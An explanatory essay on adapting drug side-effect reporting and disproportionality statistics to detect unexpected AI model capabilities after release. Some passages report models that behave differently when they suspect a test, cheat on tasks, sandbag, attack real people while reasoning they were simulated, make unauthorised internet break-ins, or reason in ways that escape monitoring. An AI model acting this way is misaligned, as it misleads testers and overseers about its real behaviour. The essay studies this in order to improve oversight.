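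Jones and colleagues also tested the method by giving a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

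These results help with the problem of scale, up to a point. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking would have required millions or billions of queries. They also ran their experiments on the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old.

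None of this helps with an ability that nobody thought to test, because calculating an elicitation probability requires a definition of the behaviour, so that someone can tell whether an answer shows it, and a collection of queries that might produce it. A developer who had defined success as naming the right street and collected enough photographs could have forecast how well o3 would do on its best cases. The researchers also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. If someone connects the model to a new tool a year later, its answers change and the old forecast no longer describes the system in use.

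### How hard the testers tried

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends checking any claim that a treatment caused no harm by asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. In AI testing, thoroughness depends largely on elicitation, and the number and length of test runs become less adequate as models take on longer tasks.

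Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts at a difficult hacking task and it fails every time. By the exact formula, the model could still succeed on up to 26% of attempts, which would be enough for a criminal. More attempts would narrow the range, but each one can take hours. GPT-6 Astra needed six hours to read the coded letter to Marshal Marmont, and ten thousand attempts of that length would take 60,000 hours, or almost seven years. A developer can run many at once but still has to pay for all of them.

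Testers can save effort by searching for prompts that produce a behaviour, or by fine-tuning the model to show it. Jones and colleagues point out that these methods can turn up behaviours too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because the search covered the wrong kind of input or stopped too early.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are a good guide to how a model will behave after release only if it acts in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In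 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may consider this possibility and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% doesn't measure how misleading the test was. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a closer measure from Anthropic's system card. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.

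Testing before release may miss some behaviour because a model can act differently when it knows it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a tester whose setup was recognisable as a test would measure about a fifth of the true rate, and running more prompts would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

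A model may also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

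Most of this evidence is about how models behave rather than what they can do. It matters for latent capabilities because a model that behaves differently in a test might also deliberately underperform, as o3 did in Apollo Research's sandbagging test. This may get harder to catch because testers often look for such motives in a model's written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

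### Would better testing be cheaper?

A developer could accept all of this and conclude that it should spend more on elicitation before release rather than on surveillance afterwards. Testing takes computing time and staff, while surveillance needs a reporting system, analysts and perhaps access to private conversations. By the time surveillance reveals a capability, a user may already have done harm with it.

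Testing before release can catch most abilities that someone can name in advance. OpenAI could have repeated its 2023 photo-location test on o3, with a score for street-level accuracy, at little cost. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a developer can afford to try many of them. Testing before release is even more important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies, and for harms so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

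For rare behaviours, however, testing before release can cost more than searching records of real use. Nobody will pay for three billion test prompts to rule out something that happens more than once a day, but users send that many in ordinary use. Searching such large records is possible, though not free. After missing the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs, for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

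Even with an unlimited budget, evaluators can't test for an ability that nobody has imagined, or use a tool that doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that pre-release evaluation remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It recommends shifting the emphasis to releasing models in stages, monitoring live usage data and handling incidents.

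A staged release can also make tests more informative, because early users send real requests. If 100,000 of those requests produce no case of a given behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three. The rule assumes random sampling, which is at least roughly true here. Jones and colleagues suggest small trial releases for the same reason, and propose updating the forecast as use grows. Early users may still differ from later ones, especially if the developer has chosen people it trusts.

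## Spontaneous reports: who sends them and what they must contain

Customers are often the first to notice when a widely used product does something new. Drug regulators have spent decades working out what information they need from them. AI developers mostly ask for reports of harms and security flaws, so someone who finds a surprising ability in a model may have nowhere obvious to report it.

### What makes a drug report valid

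Doctors, pharmacists, nurses, patients and patients' relatives can all report a suspected reaction to a medicine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines in the European Union, wants them to report even when they are unsure of the cause. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks patients to report a side effect even if the package leaflet already lists it.

A company that receives a report needs four things before it can submit the case to a regulator, according to EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of an international standard:

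- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected medicine
- at least one suspected reaction, or another problem such as an overdose

A report can meet these requirements with little identifying information. The patient's age, sex or initials can be enough, because the company only has to show that a specific person exists. The reporter can stay anonymous if the company knows they are a real person, though a forum username alone doesn't prove that. A message saying that 20 patients fell ill doesn't qualify, because nobody can match a reaction to any one of them. Identifying the patient and reporter helps reviewers avoid counting a case twice, check that it is authentic and ask follow-up questions.

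Regulators treat any unsolicited report as a suspicion that the drug caused the reaction, so the reporter doesn't have to show this, or even say it. If the reaction is both serious and "unexpected", the company has 15 days to submit the report. "Unexpected" means that the drug's official product information doesn't list the reaction, or describes something milder or different. An unexpected reaction is the closest thing in medicine to a latent capability. But while a doctor can look up a drug's product information in a minute, AI users have no comparable list of the capabilities a model's developer has established.

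A valid report may still contain too little information to be useful. In Brazil, only 4.4% of 999 reports contained enough information to judge whether the drug was responsible (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*). Some studies elsewhere rated nearly all reports as well documented, but they used different criteria. In Catalonia, 17.5% of 824 reports of serious reactions omitted the time between starting the drug and falling ill, which is one of the first things an investigator needs to know.

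### Coding, duplicates and databases

Companies keep the reporter's own words and translate them into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Without this step, a computer might count "threw up" and "vomiting" as different reactions.

A dictionary works less well for problems that its compilers didn't foresee. The FDA uses separate codes for faults in medical devices, including one for faults that no other code fits. Between early June and early October 2026, 13,293 device reports carried that code, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. The most common code, for wrong or imprecise readings, appeared 250,506 times. This problem would probably be worse for a dictionary of AI capabilities, because the most valuable reports would describe abilities that nobody had listed.

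Reviewers also have to remove duplicates. A patient and a doctor may report the same reaction, or a doctor may write to both the company and the regulator. Several companies may submit the same case from a journal article. If three patients fall ill and each case arrives three times, the database contains nine reports, which could look like a signal. Software can look for reports with similar details, but it can miss duplicates because two people often describe the same illness differently.

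Reports from around the world go into the international database, VigiBase. The European Union has its own, EudraVigilance, and the *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data for medicinal products* lets the public see part of it.

In the United States, the FDA used to process about six million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. In March 2026 it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which immediately replaced FAERS, the main drug database, and two databases for animal drugs and animal food. AEMS also displays reports from VAERS, the vaccine database that the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA planned to move reports on medical devices, human food and tobacco products to AEMS by the end of May. In June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (Chen,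 2026) described the device records as already transferred, though the FDA still writes on its own page that it "is implementing" the system.

The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, but the process for submitting them has changed much less. For vaccines, the website, reporting route and requirements are the same as before, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

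### How much goes unreported

Most drug reactions never reach these databases. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Researchers can estimate such a rate when they have an independent count of reactions, for example from closely monitoring hospital patients.

At that rate, 30 reports would represent about 500 real cases. But if the true rate for a particular reaction is 90%, the same 30 reports would represent 300 cases, and at 98% they would represent 1,500. An analyst therefore can't use the median to work out how many cases a given set of reports represents.

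Even very severe reactions often go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and Aung and colleagues note that the national programme received reports of only 4% of them, or about 27. Staff at one Australian hospital, by contrast, reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

When researchers asked physicians why they hadn't reported a reaction, 76% said it was already well known, 71% that it was too trivial and 66% that they weren't sure the drug had caused it. Physicians were most likely to report a serious, previously unknown reaction to a new drug, at 81%. That figure presumably reflects what they say they would do, since measured reporting rates are usually much lower. Even so, this preference should make under-reporting less severe for the unexpected reactions that regulators most want to hear about.

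*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that the most common reason patients didn't report reactions was ignorance, which appeared in ten of the studies. Patients didn't recognise the reaction, or didn't know that they could report it or how. Some thought reporting was their doctor's job, and others had heard nothing back after an earlier report. Patients sent only 9% of all reports in 2014, though the share had been growing.

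The 94% figure does not carry over to AI. A sick patient knows that something is wrong, but a user who gets an excellent answer may not realize that it would surprise the developer, so ignorance is likely to be an even bigger obstacle to capability reports. But people enjoy showing off what a model can do. Within a day of o3's release, users were posting about its skill at working out where photographs were taken, though they did so on social media, where a developer has to search for the posts.

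### Where an AI user can send a report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels or couldn't tell which one applied. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous.

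The comparison relies on three definitions that matter for capabilities. An *incident* is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

| Channel | What it captures | Does it accept a report that a model can do something? |
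|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | Incidents involving any company's AI, gathered from news stories; its form also covers hazards | Yes, if the ability could lead to harm |
| Monitor and reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Incidents and hazards; some governments use the framework internally, but it has no open public form | Yes, if the ability could lead to harm, but not directly from the public |
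| OpenAI's content report form | Output that breaks OpenAI's policies or falls short of expectations | Only if the output was itself a problem |
| Vulnerability programmes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Security flaws in the company's own systems | Only if the ability exposes such a flaw |
| CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University | Security vulnerabilities in any company's systems | Only if the ability exposes a vulnerability |
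| FLARE-AI | Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any AI system | Yes, if the ability could lead to harm or break a policy |

Some of the vulnerability programmes are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Their scope can be narrow. Google's programme recognises four types of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic runs an invitation-only bounty for flaws in model safety.

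Chatbots also have simpler feedback tools, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These show the developer whether a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was extraordinary or merely good.

Longpre and colleagues built the FLARE-AI reporting system in response to their survey. It is a system for third-party flaw disclosure, in which people outside the developer find and report problems. The reporter fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and can send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

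None of these channels has a category for capabilities. Five of the 12 systems in the survey accept hazards, as does FLARE-AI, so a user could report that a model can identify the exact bar in a stranger's photograph. If a user finds that a model can read Napoleonic ciphers after working unaided for six hours, that probably isn't a flaw, a hazard or an incident, but the developer might want to know that its model can work alone for that long. If users must recognise a danger before they report a capability, developers will miss reports whose importance only they could see.

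The forms also omit details an investigator would need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms have only a field for the model's name or a box for free text. The survey's list of possible form fields includes steps for reproducing a problem, but not the number of attempts or what the reporter already knew.

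### A minimum capability report

Like a drug report, a capability report needs a reporter, a product and an effect, but it has a session in place of a patient. The table below lists possible minimum contents, with an invented example in which a knitting designer tests an imaginary model called Heron 2.

| Field | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Contact details, or a session number for an anonymous report | A knitting designer who gives an email address |
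| Claimed capability | One ability, described precisely enough to test | Writes correct knitting instructions from one photograph of a finished scarf |
| Version and date | The exact version, how the user reached it, and the day | Heron 2, 3 September 2026 version, phone app, used on 14 October 2026 |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request | The app's default, which the user can't see |
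| Tools | Everything the model could use, such as web search or a program that runs code | None; web search switched off |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, memory of earlier chats | Standard reasoning and randomness; memory switched off |
| Transcript | Every full conversation, including failures, with any files | 12 conversations and 12 photographs |
| Attempts | Number of tries and successes, and how the reporter judged them | 12 scarves, one try each, 9 successes; she knitted from each set of instructions and compared the result with the original |
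| Prior knowledge | Hints in the request, whether the reporter knew the answer, and where the idea came from | She designed the scarves and never published the patterns; she named the stitch in 4 requests, and all 4 succeeded; the idea was her own |

The last field changes the success rate. The model succeeded nine times in 12, or 75%, but the designer gave it part of the answer in four of the requests. Without those four, it succeeded five times in eight, or about 63%. With only eight tries, the true rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 91%. That range is too wide to count as a measurement, but the result gives the developer good reason to run a proper test.

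Knowing where each reporter got the idea helps the developer interpret duplicate reports. If 500 people copy a prompt from a popular post and report that it works, their reports are useful evidence that the prompt is reliable, but only one person has discovered anything. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted expected many near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning rather than exact wording.

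A report must state the number of attempts so that the developer can judge whether a success was a lucky guess. If a model gets a puzzle right 1% of the time, a user who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success, and a screenshot of that success will look impressive. At DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, organisers asked participants to prepare statistically valid reports of AI flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes. But if 1,000 people each try the puzzle once and only those who succeed write in, the developer will receive about ten honest reports of one success in one attempt. A reporting form can't correct for this, because the people who failed never fill it in.

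Someone who is only mildly surprised by a model may not want to fill in nine fields. In the consultation for FLARE-AI, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted detail. For a model that runs on the developer's computers, software could resolve most of this conflict by filling in the version, system prompt, tools, settings and transcript from the session. The user would then only have to describe the ability, explain how they checked it and say what they already knew. Some developers have asked for a similar feature, an automatically generated link that identifies the session.

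Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has to supply all the information in the report, because the developer has no record of the session. The report should also include a checksum, a short code computed from the parameter file, so an investigator can tell whether the user had the original model or an altered copy.

When a report includes a full transcript, the reporter's identity matters less than it does in medicine, because the developer can usually rerun the requests. The developer can also check its logs to see whether the session took place.

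### Reports that could spread a dangerous ability

The fields that help reviewers verify a report can also help others misuse the capability it describes. If a user finds that a model can break into a common type of router, a transcript with the exact prompt and tools would show attackers how to do it. Publishing such reports in real time, as the FDA now does with drug reports, would be reckless.

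Computer security has had this problem for decades and deals with it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher privately tells the software's maker about a flaw, the maker fixes it, and the details are then made public. If the flaw affects several companies, an organization such as the CERT Coordination Center can coordinate their response. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of fixes.

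This is only a partial answer for AI, because a developer often can't repair an ability the way it would repair a bug. It can watch for misuse or train the model to refuse certain requests, but the ability may also be valuable to honest users. It can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even so, a private warning can give others time to prepare, such as the manufacturer in the router example, which could fix the router.

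Rival models may have the same ability, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a reporter who tells only one company may leave the others uninformed. Recipients also need to know whether the technique is already public, because secrecy achieves much less once it is. Only the CERT and Google forms include a question about this.

A better arrangement would split the report in two. The developer and a trusted coordinator would receive the prompt, transcript and tools, while a public database would list only the model, the date and a general description. Child safety experts gave FLARE-AI's designers similar advice about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. They suggested sending the evidence to the proper authorities and a version without it to the ordinary reporting system. For the most dangerous abilities,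 even the general description may have to wait, because attackers who know that something is possible know where to look. The remaining risk of disclosure has to be weighed against the risk of silence, since other users could find the same ability.

### Users who profit from silence

A fraudster who discovers a new use for a model won't report it, and neither will a company that has found a cheaper way to do its work and doesn't want competitors to know. Medicine has a mild version of this problem. According to Aung and colleagues, some doctors hold back reports so that they can publish their own case series.

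However, a reporting system can work even if most discoverers stay silent. If each discoverer independently has a 94% chance of staying silent (the drug figure, used here only for illustration), the chance that at least one of 50 reports the ability is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. With only five discoverers, it falls to 27%. Spontaneous reporting should therefore work best for abilities that many users can stumble on, and badly for those that take rare skill to draw out. The calculation is too optimistic if the discoverers all belong to the same criminal forum, because they share a reason to keep quiet.

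Developers could pay for reports, as they already do for security flaws. To discourage trivial claims, they could pay only when their own staff can reproduce the ability and it would change a decision about the model. Public credit might attract researchers, and legal protection might reassure those who fear trouble for testing a model's limits. But a bounty is unlikely to match what someone could earn by using an ability for fraud. For abilities that only a few people can find and exploit, developers will have to rely on complaints from victims or search their own usage records.

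## Disproportionality analysis: finding a signal among reports

Disproportionality analysis helps people decide which reports to read first when reports arrive faster than they can read them. It checks whether people report an effect for one product more often than that product's share of all reports would predict. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes such statistics as useful once a database is too large for staff to examine every report. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use the product, which can't be determined from reports alone.

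### Observed and expected reports

Suppose a public database holds 20,000 reports about what AI models can do. Of these, 1,000 concern a model called M, 100 describe a model locating people from photographs, and 20 do both.

| | Locating people from photographs | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 80 | d = 18,920 | 19,000 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

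M accounts for 5% of all reports. If its users were no more likely than other people to report photo location, M should also account for about 5% of the photo-location reports. The expected count is therefore

E = 1,000 × 100 / 20,000 = 5

The observed count, O, is 20, four times the expected count. According to Tan and colleagues, all the common methods are based on this comparison. The reports about other products serve as a control group, but a poor one, because a drug database includes only people who took a drug and suspected a problem.

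### Two ratios and their intervals

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the effect's share of M's reports by its share of the reports about all other models:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (80/19,000) = 4.75

Photo location makes up 2% of M's reports and about 0.42% of the others'. Evans, Waller and Davis compared shares within each product when they proposed the ratio for drug safety in 2001. Tan and colleagues would instead divide M's share of the photo-location reports (20 of 100) by its share of the remaining reports (980 of 19,900), which gives 4.06. Both formulas measure the same excess, but PRRs calculated with different formulas aren't directly comparable.

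Some of the excess could be luck. To allow for this, analysts calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

s = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)] ≈ 0.248

The 95% interval runs from PRR × e^(−1.96s) to PRR × e^(1.96s), which is 2.9 to 7.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 reports in cell a, since 1/20 is much larger than any other term.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds that a report about M concerns photo location are 20 to 980, and for the other models they are 80 to 18,920:

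ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc ≈ 4.8

Here s = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and the 95% interval is 2.9 to 7.9. The ROR is close to the PRR because photo location is rare in both groups. The ROR is also the same whichever way round the analyst reads the table, so it avoids the confusion over the PRR.

### Shrinking the evidence from a single report

Both ratios can mislead when the expected count is tiny. Suppose the database has 200 reports about Heron 2, the invented model that writes knitting instructions from photographs, and one of them, from a knitting designer, describes that ability. Nobody has reported it for any other model. The expected count is 200 × 1 / 20,000 = 0.01, so this single report makes the observed count 100 times the expected count. The PRR can't be calculated because its denominator is zero.

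The information component (IC) reduces the problem. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, so 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses a version that adds half a report to each count:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

The lower end of its 95% interval is approximately

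IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For M, the IC is log₂(20.5/5.5), or 1.9, with a lower limit of 1.1. For Heron 2, it is log₂(1.5/0.51), or 1.6, with a lower limit of −2.2. The added halves make little difference to M, but without them Heron 2's single knitting report would have given an IC of 6.6, which could be mistaken for strong evidence.

The gamma-Poisson shrinker, which DuMouchel introduced in 1999, gets a similar result from an explicit statistical model. It assumes that the observed count follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events, with an average of λE. The unknown λ is the signal strength: 1 if reports arrive at the expected rate, 4 if they arrive at four times that rate. The method starts with a prior distribution for λ, which describes how signal strengths vary across all the pairs of product and effect in the database.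 Most pairs should have a λ near 1 and a few should have a much higher one, so the prior combines two gamma distributions, one for each group, fitted to the whole database. The method then uses Bayes' theorem to combine this prior with the observed count for a particular pair.

Tan and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simpler prior, a single gamma distribution whose two parameters are both 0.5. The estimate of λ becomes

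(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

One report against an expected 0.01 now gives an estimate of 2.94 instead of 100, while M's ratio falls only from 4 to 3.7. The IC contains the same fraction, so under this prior the IC is the logarithm of the estimate.

Analysts using the gamma-Poisson shrinker usually look at EB05, the value that λ has a 95% chance of exceeding. With the simple prior, EB05 is about 2.5 for M and 0.3 for Heron 2. The thresholds below come from *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, a study that applied all four measures to a group of cancer drugs.

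| Measure | Estimate for M | Lower limit for M | Threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.75 | 2.9 | PRR of at least 2 and chi-squared of at least 4 |
| ROR | 4.8 | 2.9 | Lower limit above 1 and at least three reports |
| IC | 1.9 | 1.1 | Lower limit above 0 |
| Gamma-Poisson shrinker (simple prior) | 3.7 | 2.5 | EB05 above 2 |

Chi-squared measures how far the whole table departs from the expected counts. For M it is about 48, so the photo-location reports pass every test in the table.

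### Choosing a threshold

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of formula. EMA cites studies in which different measures performed about equally well when each had a suitable threshold. Tan and colleagues' search for links between opioids and mental-health effects in VigiBase shows how much the threshold can matter. For codeine, one of their methods flagged all ten effects they displayed, while the gamma-Poisson shrinker flagged six. The first method required only that λ probably exceed 1.001, while the second required it to exceed 2.

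A low threshold produces many false alarms because a computer checks so many pairs. With 50 models and 400 abilities, there are 20,000 pairs. If no model differed from the rest, and every pair had enough reports for the intervals to be accurate, about 2.5% of the pairs, or 500, would still have a lower limit above 1 by chance. In simulations, *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* found that the PRR, ROR and IC detected more real effects than the gamma-Poisson shrinker but also raised more false alarms, and that no method was best on every criterion.

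To reduce false alarms, EMA prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. A drug that raises the risk of a common illness by half may never produce a large ratio, however many reports arrive. The same is presumably true of a model that is somewhat better than other models at something they can all do.

### What a viral post does to the numbers

Suppose a video of M finding a stranger's street gets millions of views, and 100 viewers try the trick and send in reports. M itself has not changed. It now has 1,100 reports, of which 120 concern photo location:

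PRR = (120/1,100) / (80/19,000) ≈ 26

The 95% interval is 20 to 34, which is proportionally narrower than before because the formula treats each new report as an independent observation. Publicity has made the signal look stronger and more certain. Even if all 100 reports are true, they provide little evidence about whether M differs from other models, since the viewers tried the trick only on M.

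Publicity about a drug's possible harms can increase the number of reports about it, which researchers call notoriety bias. This happened in New Zealand after patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any media coverage and 79 a month during the four months when television ran stories about the drug. Newspaper coverage had a smaller effect, with about 26 reports a month. Some of the extra reports may have described real symptoms, because people who expect a drug to harm them can feel ill as a result (the nocebo effect).

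Official warnings seem to matter less. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared reports about 31 drugs before and after the FDA issued a safety alert or changed a label. Reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed level for 20, while the ROR rose for 14 and fell for 17. A few alerts had a strong and immediate effect, which an average over 31 drugs can hide, so the study goes too far in concluding that the bias does not exist in the FDA's database. But it is good evidence that analysts shouldn't dismiss every signal that follows a warning.

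Extra reports raise the PRR most for new products, which have few reports. If M had been on sale for longer and had 10,000 reports, 2% of them about photo location, the same 100 extra reports would have raised its PRR only from 4.75 to about 7. Most AI models are replaced before they get that many reports.

An analyst who knows the date of the video can recalculate the PRR from earlier reports, which gives 4.75 again. The prior-knowledge field in a capability report would also let the analyst exclude reports from people who copied the video. EMA suggests following a product's ratio over time, partly because general publicity about a drug increases reports of all its effects and so distorts the ratio less than the raw count. Following the ratio helps little here because the video was about one specific ability.

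### How one model can hide another

The same video also affects the figures for models that do not appear in it. Suppose another invented model, K, has 500 reports, and 10 of them concern photo location. Before the video, its PRR is

(10/500) / (90/19,500) ≈ 4.3

After the video, the reports about other models include the 100 new ones about M:

(10/500) / (190/19,600) ≈ 2.1

K's PRR has halved, although nothing about K or its reports has changed. The lower limit of its IC drops from 0.7 to −0.1, so an analyst who relied on the IC would stop investigating K. The PRR would still just pass its threshold.

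This is called masking, or competition bias. In *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010) used French reports of problems such as bleeding and hepatitis to study whether well-known drug reactions could hide new ones this way. The simplest remedy is to leave the dominant product out of the comparison. Without M, K's PRR is about 5.3 both before and after the video.

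That remedy requires knowing which product to leave out. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking*, which describes masking as an inherent defect of disproportionality analysis, offers a more automatic one. The researchers used an algorithm to sort more than a million drug reports into clusters, taking account of how often each drug, reaction and drug-reaction pair occurred, and then calculated the IC within each cluster.

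*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* reports that masking is seldom serious in a large drug database and mostly affects rarely reported reactions. Masking is a greater danger in small groups of products. In that study, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the comparison group of attention-deficit medicines. Comparing the other medicines directly with methylphenidate amplified their signals 4.8-fold. A database of AI reports, with one or two very popular chatbots, would look more like this small group than like the FDA's full database.

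### How well the methods work for drugs

Researchers can test these methods on old reports to see whether they would have found reactions that regulators later confirmed. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) did this with the European database. The study covered 191 products from September 2003 to March 2007. During that period, 532 reactions were added to the official product information, 405 of which the researchers classed as medically important. They flagged a drug-reaction pair if it had at least three reports and the lower limit of its PRR was above 1.

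| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRR flagged the reaction before the usual methods did | 217 | 53.6% |
| PRR flagged it afterwards | 79 | 19.6% |
| PRR did not flag it during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

For the 217 reactions flagged early, the average lead was 2.45 years. To catch them, reviewers would have had to assess 1,561 flagged pairs, or 7.2 per reaction. The researchers recommended using the method alongside the established ones, since it was slower for some reactions and missed others.

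*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* reports better results. The ROR detected between 60% and 87% of known reactions, and at least 93% of the pairs it flagged were real. It detected a larger share of reactions when there were more reports. Among reactions that began after about a week or more, it detected 60% of those with at least five reports and 74% of those with at least 15.

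Much of the difference in false alarms may come from the mix of pairs each study tested. Suppose a method flags 70% of real effects and 5% of everything else. If half the pairs tested are real effects, 93% of its flags will be correct, but if only one pair in 100 is real, just 12% will be. A working database is probably much closer to one in 100, and anyone designing a system for AI should plan for the extra investigations.

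Disproportionality analysis is particularly bad at finding an increase in a common event. The painkiller rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks, but its users often had illnesses that already put them at risk, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* concludes that health records could have revealed the problem in 2000, or 2001 at the latest. The signal appeared in spontaneous reports about four years later. A gradual increase in an AI model's persuasiveness could be missed in the same way, because each user would notice only a well-written answer.

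Even a correct flag supports only a limited conclusion. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that researchers can't use these analyses to establish cause, estimate how often an effect occurs or rank products by risk, and that many published studies overstate their findings. M's PRR of 4.75 and K's original 4.3 therefore show only that photo location makes up an unusually large share of the reports about both models, not that M is better at locating photographs.

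### Applying the method to AI models

A search of arXiv found no disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports, though one may have appeared elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several large analyses of incident databases, on subjects such as recurring types of harm and the gap between the risks developers expect and what happens. The paper also suggests that reports could show whether certain kinds of model are disproportionately involved in harm, which is close to what the PRR measures.

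The existing data would not support much of this work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the entries in the AI Incident Database by the company that deployed the system. Tesla had the most, with 39 incidents (6%), and OpenAI had 20 (3%), which implies a total of about 640. If ten of the incidents involved a particular ability, OpenAI's expected count would be 0.3. The lower limit of its IC would be below zero if OpenAI had two of those ten incidents, and just above zero if it had three. One more news story could therefore determine whether the database contained a signal, and the signal would apply to a company rather than a specific model.

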